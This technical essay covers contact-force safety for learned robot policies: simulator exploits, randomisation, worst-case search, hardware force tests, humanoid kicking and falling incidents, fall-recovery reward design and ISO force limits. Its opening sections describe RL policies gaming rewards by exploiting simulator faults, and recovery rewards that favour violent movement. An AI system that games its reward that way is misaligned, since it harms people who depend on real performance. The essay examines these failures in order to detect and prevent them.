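Reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that exploits faults in the simulator. In a simulator with a contact stiffness of 10,000 N/m, a peg pushed sideways with 20 N sinks 2 mm into the socket wall. With 0.25 mm of clearance on each side, it could slip past a rim that should have stopped it. If this brings the peg nearer its goal and so earns reward, the policy learns to push sideways. On the real robot, the same action would press the peg against solid metal.

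A policy can exploit the simulation's time step by moving fast. With a time step of 1/150 of a second, a fist moving at 5 m/s covers 3.3 cm per step, so it could pass through a thin panel between two steps without any recorded contact. A policy penalized for average force could also learn to strike so briefly that the average stays low.

IndustReal, an assembly method, measured how deeply parts overlapped during each simulated attempt. It gave attempts with some overlap less weight in training and ignored those with too much. Developers can also use smaller time steps, thicken thin parts, and penalise the highest force within each decision step instead of the average.

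To detect any remaining exploitation of simulator faults, developers can run the finished policy with a different solver and half the time step. A sound policy should still succeed about as often. If the success rate drops from 95% to 20%, the policy probably depends on a fault in the original simulator. Developers can also check the simulated forces against basic physics, as *GS-Playground* did by comparing the upward force on a cube with the cube's weight.

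### Dynamics randomisation

Developers rarely know the exact friction, mass and controller behaviour of the real robot, and these change with wear. Dynamics randomisation draws new values for these properties in each training episode, so the policy can't rely on any particular value. It has to learn to infer from its observations how the robot and parts are behaving.

Noseworthy and colleagues randomised the mass and friction of the parts as well as the controller settings. They also simulated friction in the arm's joints, which can make the real force smaller than the commanded one:

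applied force = max(0, commanded force − dead zone)

If the dead zone is 3 N, a command of 12 N produces 9 N of force, and a command of 2 N produces none. Each episode used different dead zones, so the policy learned to increase its command when the arm barely responded.

On the real arm, a policy trained without randomisation inserted the 8 mm peg in 91% of attempts, compared with 84% for the full method, a difference of three attempts that could easily be due to chance. Its mean force was 14% higher, but its average peak force was only 2% higher. It took 2.0 seconds per successful insertion, compared with 2.8 for the full method.

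These trials used one real arm, so they can't show how the policies would perform on an arm with much more friction. Tests over a range of conditions are more informative. If the force stays below its ceiling throughout the range, as the mean force did in *FORGE*'s trials with different controller gains, the policy doesn't depend on knowing the exact value of the condition being varied.

Randomising simulation parameters over a wide range doesn't guarantee that the range includes the real robot. Developers may randomise friction from 0.1 to 1.0 and still leave out a bent pin or a flexible cable. According to Acosta and colleagues, developers rarely randomise contact properties other than friction, although stiffness strongly affects peak force. They also write that randomisation works best when the ranges are small and the rest of the simulation is accurate.

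The parameter value that best reproduces real motion in a simulator can differ from the measured one. Acosta and colleagues measured a friction coefficient of 0.18 between the cube and the table. The values that best reproduced the tosses were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet, because each value also compensated for other errors in its simulator. A range of 0.15 to 0.25 would include the measured value but exclude the one that worked best in Bullet.

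Random sampling also rarely combines several extremes. If five properties vary independently, all five are in their worst tenth in only one episode in 100,000, so the policy may have practised such a combination once or never.

### Testing across a range of conditions

Developers can begin with nominal runs, which use the parts, positions and gains expected in normal use. For each attempt, they record the peak force, how long the force lasted, the impulse and the place of contact. If the policy exceeds its ceiling in these runs, they can fix that before testing harder conditions.

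They can then vary gain, friction and position error, first one at a time and then together, to map where the force approaches the ceiling. With ten values of each, there are 1,000 combinations. Running 100 ten-second attempts at each would take a real robot 278 hours. A simulator running 4,096 robots in parallel, each at normal speed, would finish in about four minutes.

Force2Act-Bench shows the value of a sweep. *Force2Act* (Murugan, Zhao and Duan, November 2026) introduced this benchmark to test how well policies regulate force. Its five simulated tasks are pivoting a block against a wall, pushing a box uphill by pressing on its top, inserting a round plug, inserting a USB connector and wiping ink off a bottle. All the policies learned from human demonstrations, not by reinforcement. Each policy makes 305 attempts, and the starting conditions are the same for every policy.

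The researchers' own policy, Force2Act, scales its planned force with the force it measures. Between plans, it uses simple friction-based laws to adjust how hard the robot presses. For example, when the robot presses on a block to move it, the pressing force increases with the sideways load. Force2Act succeeded in 93.8% of all attempts, and the best comparison policy, ACP, in 77.0%. Almost half of the attempts were block pivoting, where Force2Act did especially well. If every task counted equally, the success rates would be 92.7% and 82.0%.

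These averages obscure a large difference on heavier blocks. ACP pivoted blocks of 0.4 to 0.6 kg in 96% of attempts, but its success rate fell to 76% at 0.7 kg, 20% at 0.8 kg and zero at 0.9 kg. Force2Act succeeded in at least 88% of attempts at every mass. Its typical contact force rose from 25.6 N with the lightest block to 34.3 N with the heaviest, so its success depended on pressing harder.

The benchmark does not test whether any of these forces is excessive. An attempt succeeds if the block stands up or the plug goes in, whatever the peak force. Bottle wiping comes closest to limiting force, because the attempt fails if the bottle moves by more than 15 mm. All contacts are rigid, so nothing deforms under the load. In separate trials on a real robot, one comparison policy was counted as successful in 17 of 20 attempts to push a box up a slope, even though it managed this only by pressing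 far harder than in the demonstrations.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), identifies a shortage of safety benchmarks for robot manipulation. Kim and colleagues accept reliability and robustness as evidence of safety only when researchers tie them to reducing a hazard. Developers could adapt Force2Act-Bench by setting a maximum force for each task, based on damage tests, and failing every attempt that exceeds it.

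The real-robot trials also show why a simulated score isn't enough. ACP pushed the box across a flat surface in all ten simulated attempts. Murugan and colleagues trained it on separate demonstrations for the real robot, where it failed in all 20 attempts because the tool tilted and slid off the box. Force2Act succeeded in 18 of 20 real attempts.

### Searching for the worst case

A sweep tests values chosen in advance, so it can miss a dangerous combination that falls between them. Adversarial testing searches for such combinations. An algorithm runs the policy under random conditions, keeps the conditions that produced the highest peak force, changes them slightly and runs the policy again. This search might find that a peg 3 mm off centre causes 60 N of force only when friction is high and someone nudges the arm just before contact.

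In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to learned controllers for a simulated humanoid and a simulated racing car. A well-trained controller fails so rarely that there are few failures to guide a search. So they used data from weaker versions of the same controller to train a second network to predict failures, and used its predictions to choose difficult starting conditions. They report finding failures several orders of magnitude faster than random testing, in minutes to hours instead of days. Random testing sometimes missed failures even when it used as much computing as the training had.

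The study's method also applies to contact force, although the study wasn't about it, because early versions of a peg policy make many hard contacts. The method works best if the final policy still fails in ways similar to those early versions. If a search finds no failures, there may still be some in cases it didn't cover.

Developers also have to check that a bad case is real, because a search for high force finds errors in the contact solver just as readily. If a 400 N peak disappears with a smaller time step, it is probably an artefact. If it remains, developers can reproduce the conditions on hardware, starting at low speed.

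Finding a 400 N blow doesn't reveal how often it will happen. Rare-event sampling estimates this by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for the difference. For example, a worn gripper might affect one insertion in 10,000. Among 100,000 ordinary simulated attempts, only about ten would include it. The team could instead run 1,000 attempts with a worn gripper. If 50 exceed the ceiling, the rate with wear is 5%, and worn grippers contribute

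0.05 × 1/10,000 = 5 violations per million insertions

The estimate is only as accurate as the one-in-10,000 figure for worn grippers. If worn grippers are ten times as common as that, they will cause ten times as many violations.

### What a clean record shows

When a policy completes every test without exceeding the ceiling, its true rate of violations may still be above zero. If the probability of a violation is p, the probability of n clean independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

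(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 45 | about 6.7% |
| 305 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% |

Even the third row may not be good enough. A robot that inserts 1,000 connectors a day with a violation rate of 0.1% would exceed the ceiling about once a day. If one attempt in the test exceeds the ceiling, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n.

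The bound also requires the attempts to be independent and drawn from the conditions of actual use. Repeating one simulated attempt 3,000 times with the same random numbers provides no more evidence than running it once. If the test never includes worn parts, the bound doesn't apply to worn parts. The bound applies only to the policy that was tested, so the team has to restart the count after retraining.

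Most importantly, a bound from simulation applies only to the simulated robot. For example, the 2 kg gripper might have a ceiling of 100 N and strike a surface with a stiffness of 1,000,000 N/m, which the simulator models as 10,000 N/m. In three million simulated impacts at 0.5 m/s, the peak force would always be 71 N, so the formula would give an upper bound of one violation per million impacts. At the same speed, every impact on the real surface would reach 707 N.

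More trials reduce uncertainty due to chance, but they repeat any error in the contact model. Randomising the stiffness between 5,000 and 20,000 N/m wouldn't help either, because the peaks would range from 50 to 100 N and still pass. Only measurements of the real contact can show how far off the model is. The reflex policy's palm forces are known only from simulation, so they can support a trend but not an estimate of the force on a real box.

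### Instrumented hardware tests

Developers can run fewer tests on hardware than in simulation, so they have to choose them carefully. The hardware tests should include normal use, the conditions where the sweep came closest to the ceiling, and the worst cases from the adversarial search. A test team can start with a dummy part and low speeds, then move toward the intended speed only while the measured forces remain acceptable.

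Cha and colleagues ran a small hardware sweep that measured damage directly. Their robot placed cardboard boxes on a shelf at three controller gains, with ten new boxes for each, and they counted a box as damaged if the tape came off its seam. At the lowest gain, no box was damaged, but only four reached the shelf. At the middle gain, all ten arrived undamaged. At the highest, nine arrived and two of the ten were damaged. The middle setting is clearly the best of the three, but ten clean trials still allow a damage rate of up to 26%. (For so few trials, 3/n is slightly too high.)

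Cha and colleagues also give an example of why such tests need separate sensors. They estimate finger force from joint positions, which works when the force moves the joints. But when they pressed on the fingertips so that the finger's structure carried the load, which averaged 10.9 N, the force could change considerably with little effect on the joint readings. A test based on the robot's joint data could miss such loads.

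The measuring device also affects the result. The one in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) contains a spring with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. If the 2 kg gripper hit it at 0.5 m/s, the peak force would be about 194 N, between the 71 N of the soft contact and the 707 N of the stiff one. The spring therefore has to be about as stiff as whatever the robot might hit. The researchers made 98 measurements on each of two industrial arms at different distances and heights, and discarded readings above 500 N, the device's recommended limit. Discarding those readings is reasonable when building a map, but in a safety test they have to count as failures.

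A single impact is an unreliable measure of contact force, even at a fixed speed. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 impacts at 0.4 m/s, measured against a limit of 140 N. After correction for foam on the measuring device, the forces had a mean of 117 N and a standard deviation of 53 N. The paper attributes the spread to how squarely the robot hit the device and when the robot received the stop command. The mean is below the limit, but if the forces follow a bell curve, about a third of the impacts exceeded it. The paper's two models had predicted 175 and 210 N, which are above the mean but below the 223 N of an impact two standard deviations above it.

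Developers can use such measurements to correct the simulation. They run the same commands on the real and simulated robots and compare the peak force of each contact. If the real peak is up to 1.6 times the simulated one, a real ceiling of 50 N requires simulated peaks below about 31 N. A small sample may miss the largest ratio, so they need to set the simulated limit lower still. A new part material, fingertip or speed range can also change the ratio, and developers then have to measure it again.

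## Humanoid robots that kick, fall and recover near people

Hardware tests cover the objects that developers expect a robot to touch, but a humanoid performing in a shopping mall can also hit a bystander. Kicking for an audience requires no contact force, so almost any force is excessive if the kick hits a spectator. The robot may still have moved exactly as its developers specified.

To get up after a fall, a 32 kg robot has to push against the floor with more than 300 N. The same push is dangerous if the foot hits the face of someone bending over the robot, and a policy that uses only the robot's joint sensors can't easily distinguish the floor from a person.

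### A fall in February 2026

In February 2026, a video circulated of a Unitree G1 losing its balance in front of a crowd in China. According to Futurism, the robot hit the ground and thrashed its limbs in all directions, striking a man in the nose. The man, who appears to be the robot's operator, later squats on the ground with his nose bleeding.

Reports differ on what he was doing. According to Futurism, he had tried to grab the robot to stop it from tipping over. Origo's *Ha másnak nem, akkor verőlegénynek beválhatnak a robotok* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says he jumped in to pick it up after it fell. A rule to stay away from fallen robots might have protected him in Origo's account, but in Futurism's he was already within reach when the robot fell.

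The explanation of the thrashing comes from Eren Chen, who shared the footage and says he works for Booster Robotics, another robot maker. In a post dated 18 February, which Futurism reproduces, he wrote that Unitree's robot is "trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". He also mentioned a possible fracture, which none of the reports confirms.

Chen says he works for a competitor, and his post cites no evidence from Unitree's training code. The footage fits his explanation, and Futurism found other videos in which fallen G1s often, though not always, thrash. But the policy for the performance might instead have still been running, sending a robot on its back commands meant for a standing one, and the footage would fit that fault too. A log of which policy was active would settle the question.

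None of the reports on this fall, or on the kick that followed in June, includes a reply from Unitree. The company also didn't respond when Global Times asked for comment on a later accident, in which a new model lost part of a leg after a failed flip (*Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo*, 2026).

### A kick in Xinjiang

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot in a blue wig performed martial arts at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Sing Tao Headline's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026) describes the footage. The robot moves forward on a rainbow-coloured carpet, punching and kicking, while children and parents watch from close by. It suddenly turns and kicks a boy of about six, who doubles over. Another boy pulls him back, and the robot stops and retreats.

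The foot struck the boy's abdomen, and his parent later said he was all right. The footage shows no cordon and nobody keeping the crowd back, according to a Taiwanese report, 自由時報's *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026). Several outlets identify the robot as a G1, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* describes it as "likely" a G1 and the exact cause of the kick as unestablished.

The reports also differ on who or what was controlling the robot. The Taiwanese report, drawing on Chinese media, states that the park's manager was operating it. Gadget Review's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* states, without naming a source, that the child wandered too close to a robot performing a pre-scripted routine. Both could be true, since an operator can start a recorded sequence. The robot's retreat suggests that someone was steering it at that point, but a routine could also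 have ended that way.

If an operator chose the moment of the kick, they could have waited for the boy to move. If the sequence ran by itself, someone needed to clear the area before starting it. In a subheading of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026), engineers call the robot's behaviour "as intended", but the article names no engineer. The reports also don't establish whether reinforcement learning produced the kick.

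Nobody measured the force of the kick. Futurism reports that the G1 weighs roughly 70 pounds (32 kg) and has a joint torque of over 100 N·m. These figures aren't enough to calculate the force of a kick, but the impact formula given earlier provides a rough estimate. For a foot moving at 5 m/s, with an assumed moving mass of 2 kg and contact stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the peak force would be 707 N.

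### Other people within reach

A more serious injury had happened on 12 November 2025 at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that a remote-controlled robot suddenly moved forward and kicked a five-year-old in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. A museum official said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. The company running the exhibits confirmed that Unitree made the robot, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊.

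The magazine also reports that a humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its planned path in a Chengdu shopping centre in February 2026 and knocked over an elderly spectator. In March, a dancing robot in Shaanxi struck a child in the face with its arm and continued its routine, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026).

These accidents had different causes, and an operator's misjudgement, a navigation error and a flawed recovery policy each need a different fix. In each case, though, someone was close enough for a moving robot to hit. Makers of humanoids told Mint that they didn't know of anyone seriously hurt by such a robot. This is weak evidence of safety, because the museum injury drew wide press attention only about nine months after it happened.

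### How a policy learns to stand up

Published research shows how developers train fall recovery, although Unitree's own method may differ. In *HiFAR* (2025), a simulated humanoid starts each attempt in one of six poses, three face down and three face up. One of its main rewards depends on height:

R = exp(−σ × (h − h_des)²)

Here h is the height of the robot's base, usually the pelvis, h_des is the desired height, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as h moves away from h_des. Other terms reward standing and an upright orientation, and penalize torque, joint speed, acceleration, power and abrupt changes in action.

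*ReLoco* (2026) uses a similar reward for torso height, with a target of 1.261 and a width of 0.5. If these are in metres, the robot receives about 0.02 for each second its torso is at 0.3 m, 0.43 at 0.8 m, and 0.99 at 1.2 m. Penalties on torque, acceleration and joint limits apply both while the robot gets up and after it is upright.

Chen's phrase "whatever it takes" is too strong for these policies, because strenuous movements reduce their reward. But the penalties measure effort and strain on the robot. None of *HiFAR*'s reward terms measures harm to a person, so a leg swing that reaches someone's face is penalized about as much as one through empty air.

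Rewarding height at every time step also encourages fast recovery. Suppose an attempt lasts ten seconds and each second of standing earns 1. A slow recovery takes four seconds and incurs penalties of 0.5. A fast one takes one second but incurs penalties of 2.5 because the robot swings its legs hard.

| When standing earns reward | Slow recovery | Fast recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the attempt | 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 | 9 − 2.5 = 6.5 |
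| In the last two seconds only | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The second scheme comes from *Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators* (2023), which trained a four-legged robot with an arm. The scheme rewarded standing only in the last two seconds of each attempt and penalised high impacts and joint acceleration throughout. Getting up early earned no extra reward, so the robot could get up slowly.

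*AGILE* (2026) instead gives a bonus for standing that is so much larger than the posture rewards that training has to rescale the rewards. The policies learned from a stored collection of fallen poses and transferred successfully to real G1 and Booster T1 robots. As in the peg task, a large enough bonus can outweigh the penalties on a violent movement. The problem Chen describes could therefore affect his employer's robots as well as Unitree's.

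The simulated robots usually practise without people around them. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists varied terrain, changes in the motors, and trips, slips and shoves among the conditions in the company's walking simulator. The shoves teach the robot to stay upright when pushed, but they don't come from a simulated person whom the robot could injure.

Developers could add simulated people to training and penalise contact with them, but this would help only if the deployed robot could detect people. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) trained a larger Unitree humanoid, the H1-2, to reach a target height for its centre of mass. On the real robot, the policy uses only proprioception, the robot's sense of its own position and motion. It can't detect someone leaning over the robot, so the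 most it could learn from simulated people is to get up gently every time.

Limiting joint speed would be a simpler start. If a leg reaches 0.6 m from the hip and the hip turns at 10 radians per second, the foot moves at 6 m/s. Limiting the hip to 2 radians per second reduces this to 1.2 m/s and, by the impact formula, cuts the peak force by 80%. Some robots may need momentum to get off the floor, and with this limit they would lie there until someone helped.

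### Falling softly

A robot can also learn to fall with less damage. If the centre of mass of a 32 kg robot drops half a metre, the fall releases 157 J, more than 500 times the 0.3 J limit in the handover trials of Mulkana and colleagues. Stopping the robot over 20 cm instead of 2 cm reduces the average force from about 8,200 N to about 1,100 N.

*SafeFall* (2025) applies this principle to the G1. A small neural network monitors the robot's motion, and when it predicts an unavoidable fall, a separate policy takes over. This policy lengthens the impact, spreads the force and keeps fragile parts away from the ground. The project tested the system on a real G1 in forward, backward and sideways falls, and in falls caused by a rope while the robot ran at 3 m/s. The paper reports significant improvements over unprotected falls.

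The robot in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned to protect its head, torso and pelvis in a fall by bracing its upper arms in a triangle and spreading its legs to lower its centre of mass. A falling person might sacrifice an arm to save the head, but according to the paper, metal parts absorb blows poorly and do not heal.

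These policies protect the robot, but the movements they use can endanger people nearby. Spreading the legs, for example, increases the area the robot sweeps as it falls. A reward for low impact on the robot may favour landing on a person, because a person is softer than concrete. To protect bystanders, developers would have to include them in training and measure the force on a dummy lying or standing where the robot falls.

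Padding helps whatever the policy does. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines soft protective material with a policy that copies expert falls and turns the robot so that the protected parts land first. The material should also reduce the peak force if those parts hit a person, but thicker padding does not reduce the weight on a person once the robot has come to rest on them.

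Falling and getting up can also conflict, because a robot that lands softly may immediately start swinging its limbs to stand. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) trains one policy for the fall, stabilisation and recovery. Its reward discourages leftover movement only once the robot is upright, although the movement before then matters more to someone kneeling beside the fallen robot.

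### Yielding to a push

In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a G1 to yield when its arms meet a person or object. Most policies that copy human movements treat an outside push as a disturbance and resist it. In a hug, the arms therefore keep closing towards their target positions even when a person is between them.

Their method rewards the policy more when the simulated robot moves like a simple model. In this model, a virtual spring and damper pull each shoulder, elbow and hand towards its target, while another spring represents contact. When the robot presses on something, the contact spring pulls back towards the point of first touch. When someone moves the robot's arm, this spring pulls towards a posture taken from recordings of people.

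Training exposed the arms to pushes of up to about 25 N, sometimes on one joint and sometimes on all six points at once. During 40% of training there was no outside force, so the policy also practised moving normally. Lu and colleagues limited the pull towards the target as follows:

limited force = force × min(1, limit / size of force)

With a limit of 10 N, a pull of 40 N becomes 10 N and a pull of 6 N stays the same. As in *FORGE*, the policy takes the limit as an input. Here the user can set it between 5 and 15 N, choosing a low limit for a handshake and a higher one for firmer support.

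The reported peak forces, measured with force gauges and a waist pad containing 40 pressure sensors, were consistently lower than with the comparison policies. On the real robot, forces still exceeded the chosen limit by 1 to 3 N. For a 5 N handshake, that is 20 to 60% over the limit, but the force is still small.

The limit applies separately to each of the six points. If all six press at 15 N, the forces add up to 90 N, although they may point in different directions around the body. The limit also applies to the model that the policy learns to imitate, not to the motors, so it cannot replace a run-time limit.

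The method makes only the upper body yield, so it would not have softened a kick. The legs can't simply adopt the same force limit, because two legs pushing with 15 N each could support a robot of only about 3 kg. A humanoid has to keep its supporting leg stiff while it lets a free arm or leg yield, and the legs swap roles with every step. During a fall, an arm may have to stop yielding and brace, perhaps against the person the robot was hugging.

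### Distance, detection and collapse

Keeping people out of reach requires no learning. If the robot has to stop when someone approaches, the minimum distance is roughly

distance = reach + stopping time × (robot's speed + person's speed)

If a kick reaches 0.8 m, the robot advances at 1 m/s, a child runs towards it at 2 m/s, and the operator and robot together need one second to stop, the required distance is 0.8 + 1 × (1 + 2) = 3.8 m. A line half a metre from the carpet would be far too close. The robots in Urumqi and Xiangyang moved forward before they struck, so the line also has to allow for drift during the routine.

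An amusement-park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that his staff clear the area before any large movement and use a safety attendant as well as an operator. They also forbid large, fast movements while the robot interacts with children. He said the industry has no common standard and such precautions depend on each venue's goodwill. A physical barrier is more dependable than an attendant, who has to notice a child and react in time.

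Person detection could replace some of this attention. Mint reports that Nvidia has announced a system that stops a humanoid when sensor data indicate unsafe conditions, and that Fort Robotics combines information from the robot and from devices mounted around the workspace. These descriptions come from the companies selling the products, and the article gives no measured stopping distances.

The robot has to detect people before it begins a kick. A foot moving at 5 m/s covers its last metre in 0.2 seconds, and a robot standing on one leg may fall if it freezes. The software should check everywhere the leg could reach and everywhere the robot might land if it lost its balance, and refuse to start the movement if anyone is there. Detecting people on the far side of the robot's body, or a small child below the camera's view, would require sensors placed elsewhere.

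If a fall is unavoidable, a robot can control where it lands. David Reger, founder of Neura Robotics, says the company's 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid, 4NE1, tries to regain its balance when it detects a problem such as an unresponsive knee, and if that fails, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. He says the design is meant to minimise risk to people nearby, but Mint does not report any measurement of the force on anyone beside the robot.

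If a robot 1.3 m tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the ground at about 6.2 m/s, 1.3 m from its feet. If its legs fold instead and its body drops straight down by half a metre, it lands at no more than about 3.1 m/s and stays close to where it stood. Working motors can slow the drop further. However, a failed knee may leave the leg straight, so developers would have to test the collapse with each joint disabled in turn.

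### When going limp is dangerous

An emergency stop that cuts power prevents further driven movement, but it also removes the torque that holds a humanoid up. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned in Mint that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". The G1's weight alone would press on a person beneath it with up to about 310 N, and the 4NE1's with up to about 780 N. The impact of the fall would add much more force.

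The safest response depends on where the robot and the person are:

| Situation | Effect of cutting power | Safer response, if the joints still work |
|---|---|---|
| Standing beside someone | The robot may fall on them | Squat or collapse in place |
| In the middle of a kick | Momentum carries the leg on, then the robot may fall | Slow the leg and put the foot down |
| Lying on the floor, person approaching | The limbs stop swinging | Stay limp until the area is clear |
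| Lying on top of someone | The weight stays on them | Hold still while people lift the robot, or move off slowly |

Going limp makes most sense when the robot is already on the floor and nobody is underneath it. In the February incident, a limp robot would have lain still for the operator to pick up instead of kicking at him. If the robot later has to stand by itself, a person could clear the area and then start a slow recovery. A show would have to pause for a minute, which seems acceptable.

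Choosing a safe response is harder when a robot is standing, because the movements that prevent a fall can also injure someone. A quick step to one side might keep an 80 kg machine from landing on a child but crush another person's foot. Wheels avoid much of this conflict. Dexmate puts its robots' batteries and electronics in a wheeled base, which lowers the centre of mass, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robots will not fall. Their arms can still hit people, but the robots don't have to balance on two legs after an emergency stop.

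## Standards for acceptable contact force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published figures for how hard an industrial robot may hit or press against a person. They appeared in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 and have been part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, since February 2025. The figures mark roughly the point at which contact starts to hurt. They apply to people at work, so they don't set an acceptable force for contact with a connector, another robot or a child at a show.

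### From ISO/TS 15066 to ISO 10218

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot, which ISO (2025) treats as "partly completed machinery". Part 2 covers the finished application, meaning the robot together with its tool, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machinery (ISO, 2025). The same arm can therefore be acceptable when it passes someone a foam block and unacceptable when it holds a knife. For this reason, ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and describes only applications as collaborative. A learned policy presumably counts as part of the task program. If so, retraining the policy changes the application, and the developer has to assess the risks again.

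*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of the force and pressure limits, reports that they went into Annex M of Part 2 unchanged. Annex M is informative, meaning it offers guidance. Annex C, on how reliable safety functions have to be, is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to meet it. The main text of Part 2 also has clauses on limiting power and force and on verifying that an application respects the limits of the human body.

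Limiting power and force is one way to let people and robots share a space. A robot can also slow down or stop as someone approaches, or move only when a person guides it by hand. Zanella and colleagues point out that, of the four methods in ISO/TS 15066, only power and force limiting accounts for physical contact between a moving robot and a person, which is why the limits matter for this method.

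### Clamped and free contact

ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp a body part, such as a hand between a gripper and a table. In transient contact, which lasts less than half a second, the body part is free to recoil. People tolerate a brief load better than a sustained one, so ISO/TS 15066 sets the transient limits at least twice as high as the quasi-static ones.

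One accident can involve both limits. If a gripper pins the back of someone's non-dominant hand, the force may reach 280 N in the first half-second but then has to stay within 140 N, as *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) explains. The force limit for the chest comes from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023), and the pressure limits from Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*:

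| Body region | Force, clamped | Pressure, clamped | Force, brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest (pressure at the breastbone) | 140 N | 120 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 140 N | 190 N/cm² | 280 N |

These force limits are well above the 50 N that the *ContactRL* project chose for contact with a palm.

A contact must meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. On the breastbone, a blunt corner with an area of 0.5 cm² may press with at most 60 N, because that force produces the maximum allowed pressure of 120 N/cm². The allowed force rises with the area until it reaches the force limit of 140 N at about 1.2 cm². Even a padded surface of 50 cm² may press with at most 140 N.

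Zanella and colleagues suggest adjusting the force limit to the actual contact area, so that 2 cm² instead of 1 cm² would allow twice the speed. This is correct only while the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. Behrens and Pliske describe the force limit as a maximum that doesn't increase with contact area, so a developer who followed the suggestion without applying that maximum could allow too much force.

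### Where the numbers come from

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study that measured the pressure at which pain begins at 29 points on the body in 100 healthy adults. The force limits have a weaker basis, because German accident insurers had compiled them earlier, largely from the literature. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, write that the existing limits come from a literature survey and that nobody has verified them on human subjects. Their statement can apply only to the force limits, since the Mainz team tested volunteers.

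Between 2015 and 2019, the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF ran its own tests to replace the provisional figures. To test clamping, Behrens, Pliske and their colleagues pressed a rod against the volunteer's body. An operator turned a crank to increase the force, and the volunteer used a hand-held switch to release the rod at the first slight pain. To test impacts, they swung a pendulum of about 6.5 or 16.5 kg into the volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they couldn't tense their muscles in advance.

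The researchers used a small aluminium block to find pressure limits and a foam disc 3 cm across to find force limits. They tested every point on the list except the neck muscle, where a blow could affect nerves that control vital functions. For the neck, they estimated a limit from the jaw muscle. The results for three places show how much the limits depend on the study:

| Place on the body | Clamping pressure, Mainz | Clamping pressure, Fraunhofer | Clamping force, Fraunhofer | Impact force, Fraunhofer |
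|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 120 N/cm² | 70 N/cm² | 90 N | 110 N |
| Abdomen | 140 N/cm² | 40 N/cm² | 60 N | 80 N |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 190 N/cm² | 180 N/cm² | 140 N | 250 N |

The two studies report similar pressures for the hand, but their pressures for the abdomen differ by a factor of more than three. Behrens and Pliske don't believe the Mainz pressures reflect people's real pain thresholds, and they recommend their own for future standards. They also cite a South Korean study with results similar to theirs. However, their clamping pressures come from a control group of only about ten people, compared with 100 in Mainz.

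The results also cast doubt on the rule that a brief impact may be twice as strong as a clamping force. The ratio was close to two for the back of the hand, at 1.8, but only 1.2 for the breastbone. The impact figures for the breastbone come from 20 people.

The limits also allow more pain than the phrase "pain threshold" suggests. Those in ISO/TS 15066 are meant to be at the third quartile of the measured thresholds, so about three people in four would already feel some pain at the limit. In the clamping tests on the breastbone, pain began at 59 N or less in half of the measurements, and the lowest value was 9.9 N. The limit derived from these tests is 90 N.

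All of the volunteers were adults, so these figures do not establish what contact force is acceptable for a child, such as the boy whom a robot kicked in Urumqi.

### How fast the robot may move

A force limit is hard to apply before contact happens, so ISO/TS 15066 converts it into a speed limit. It models the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them that represents the flesh. The force peaks when the spring is at its shortest, which is when both masses move at the same speed.

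Because momentum is conserved, that common speed is m_R × v / (m_R + m_H), where m_R is the moving mass of the robot, m_H the mass of the body part and v the robot's speed before contact. The kinetic energy lost up to that moment is ½ × μ × v², with

μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

This quantity, the reduced mass, is always smaller than either of the two masses. The spring stores the lost energy. A spring of stiffness k stores F² / (2k) when it pushes with force F, so setting the two energies equal gives the highest allowed speed:

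v = F / √(μ × k)

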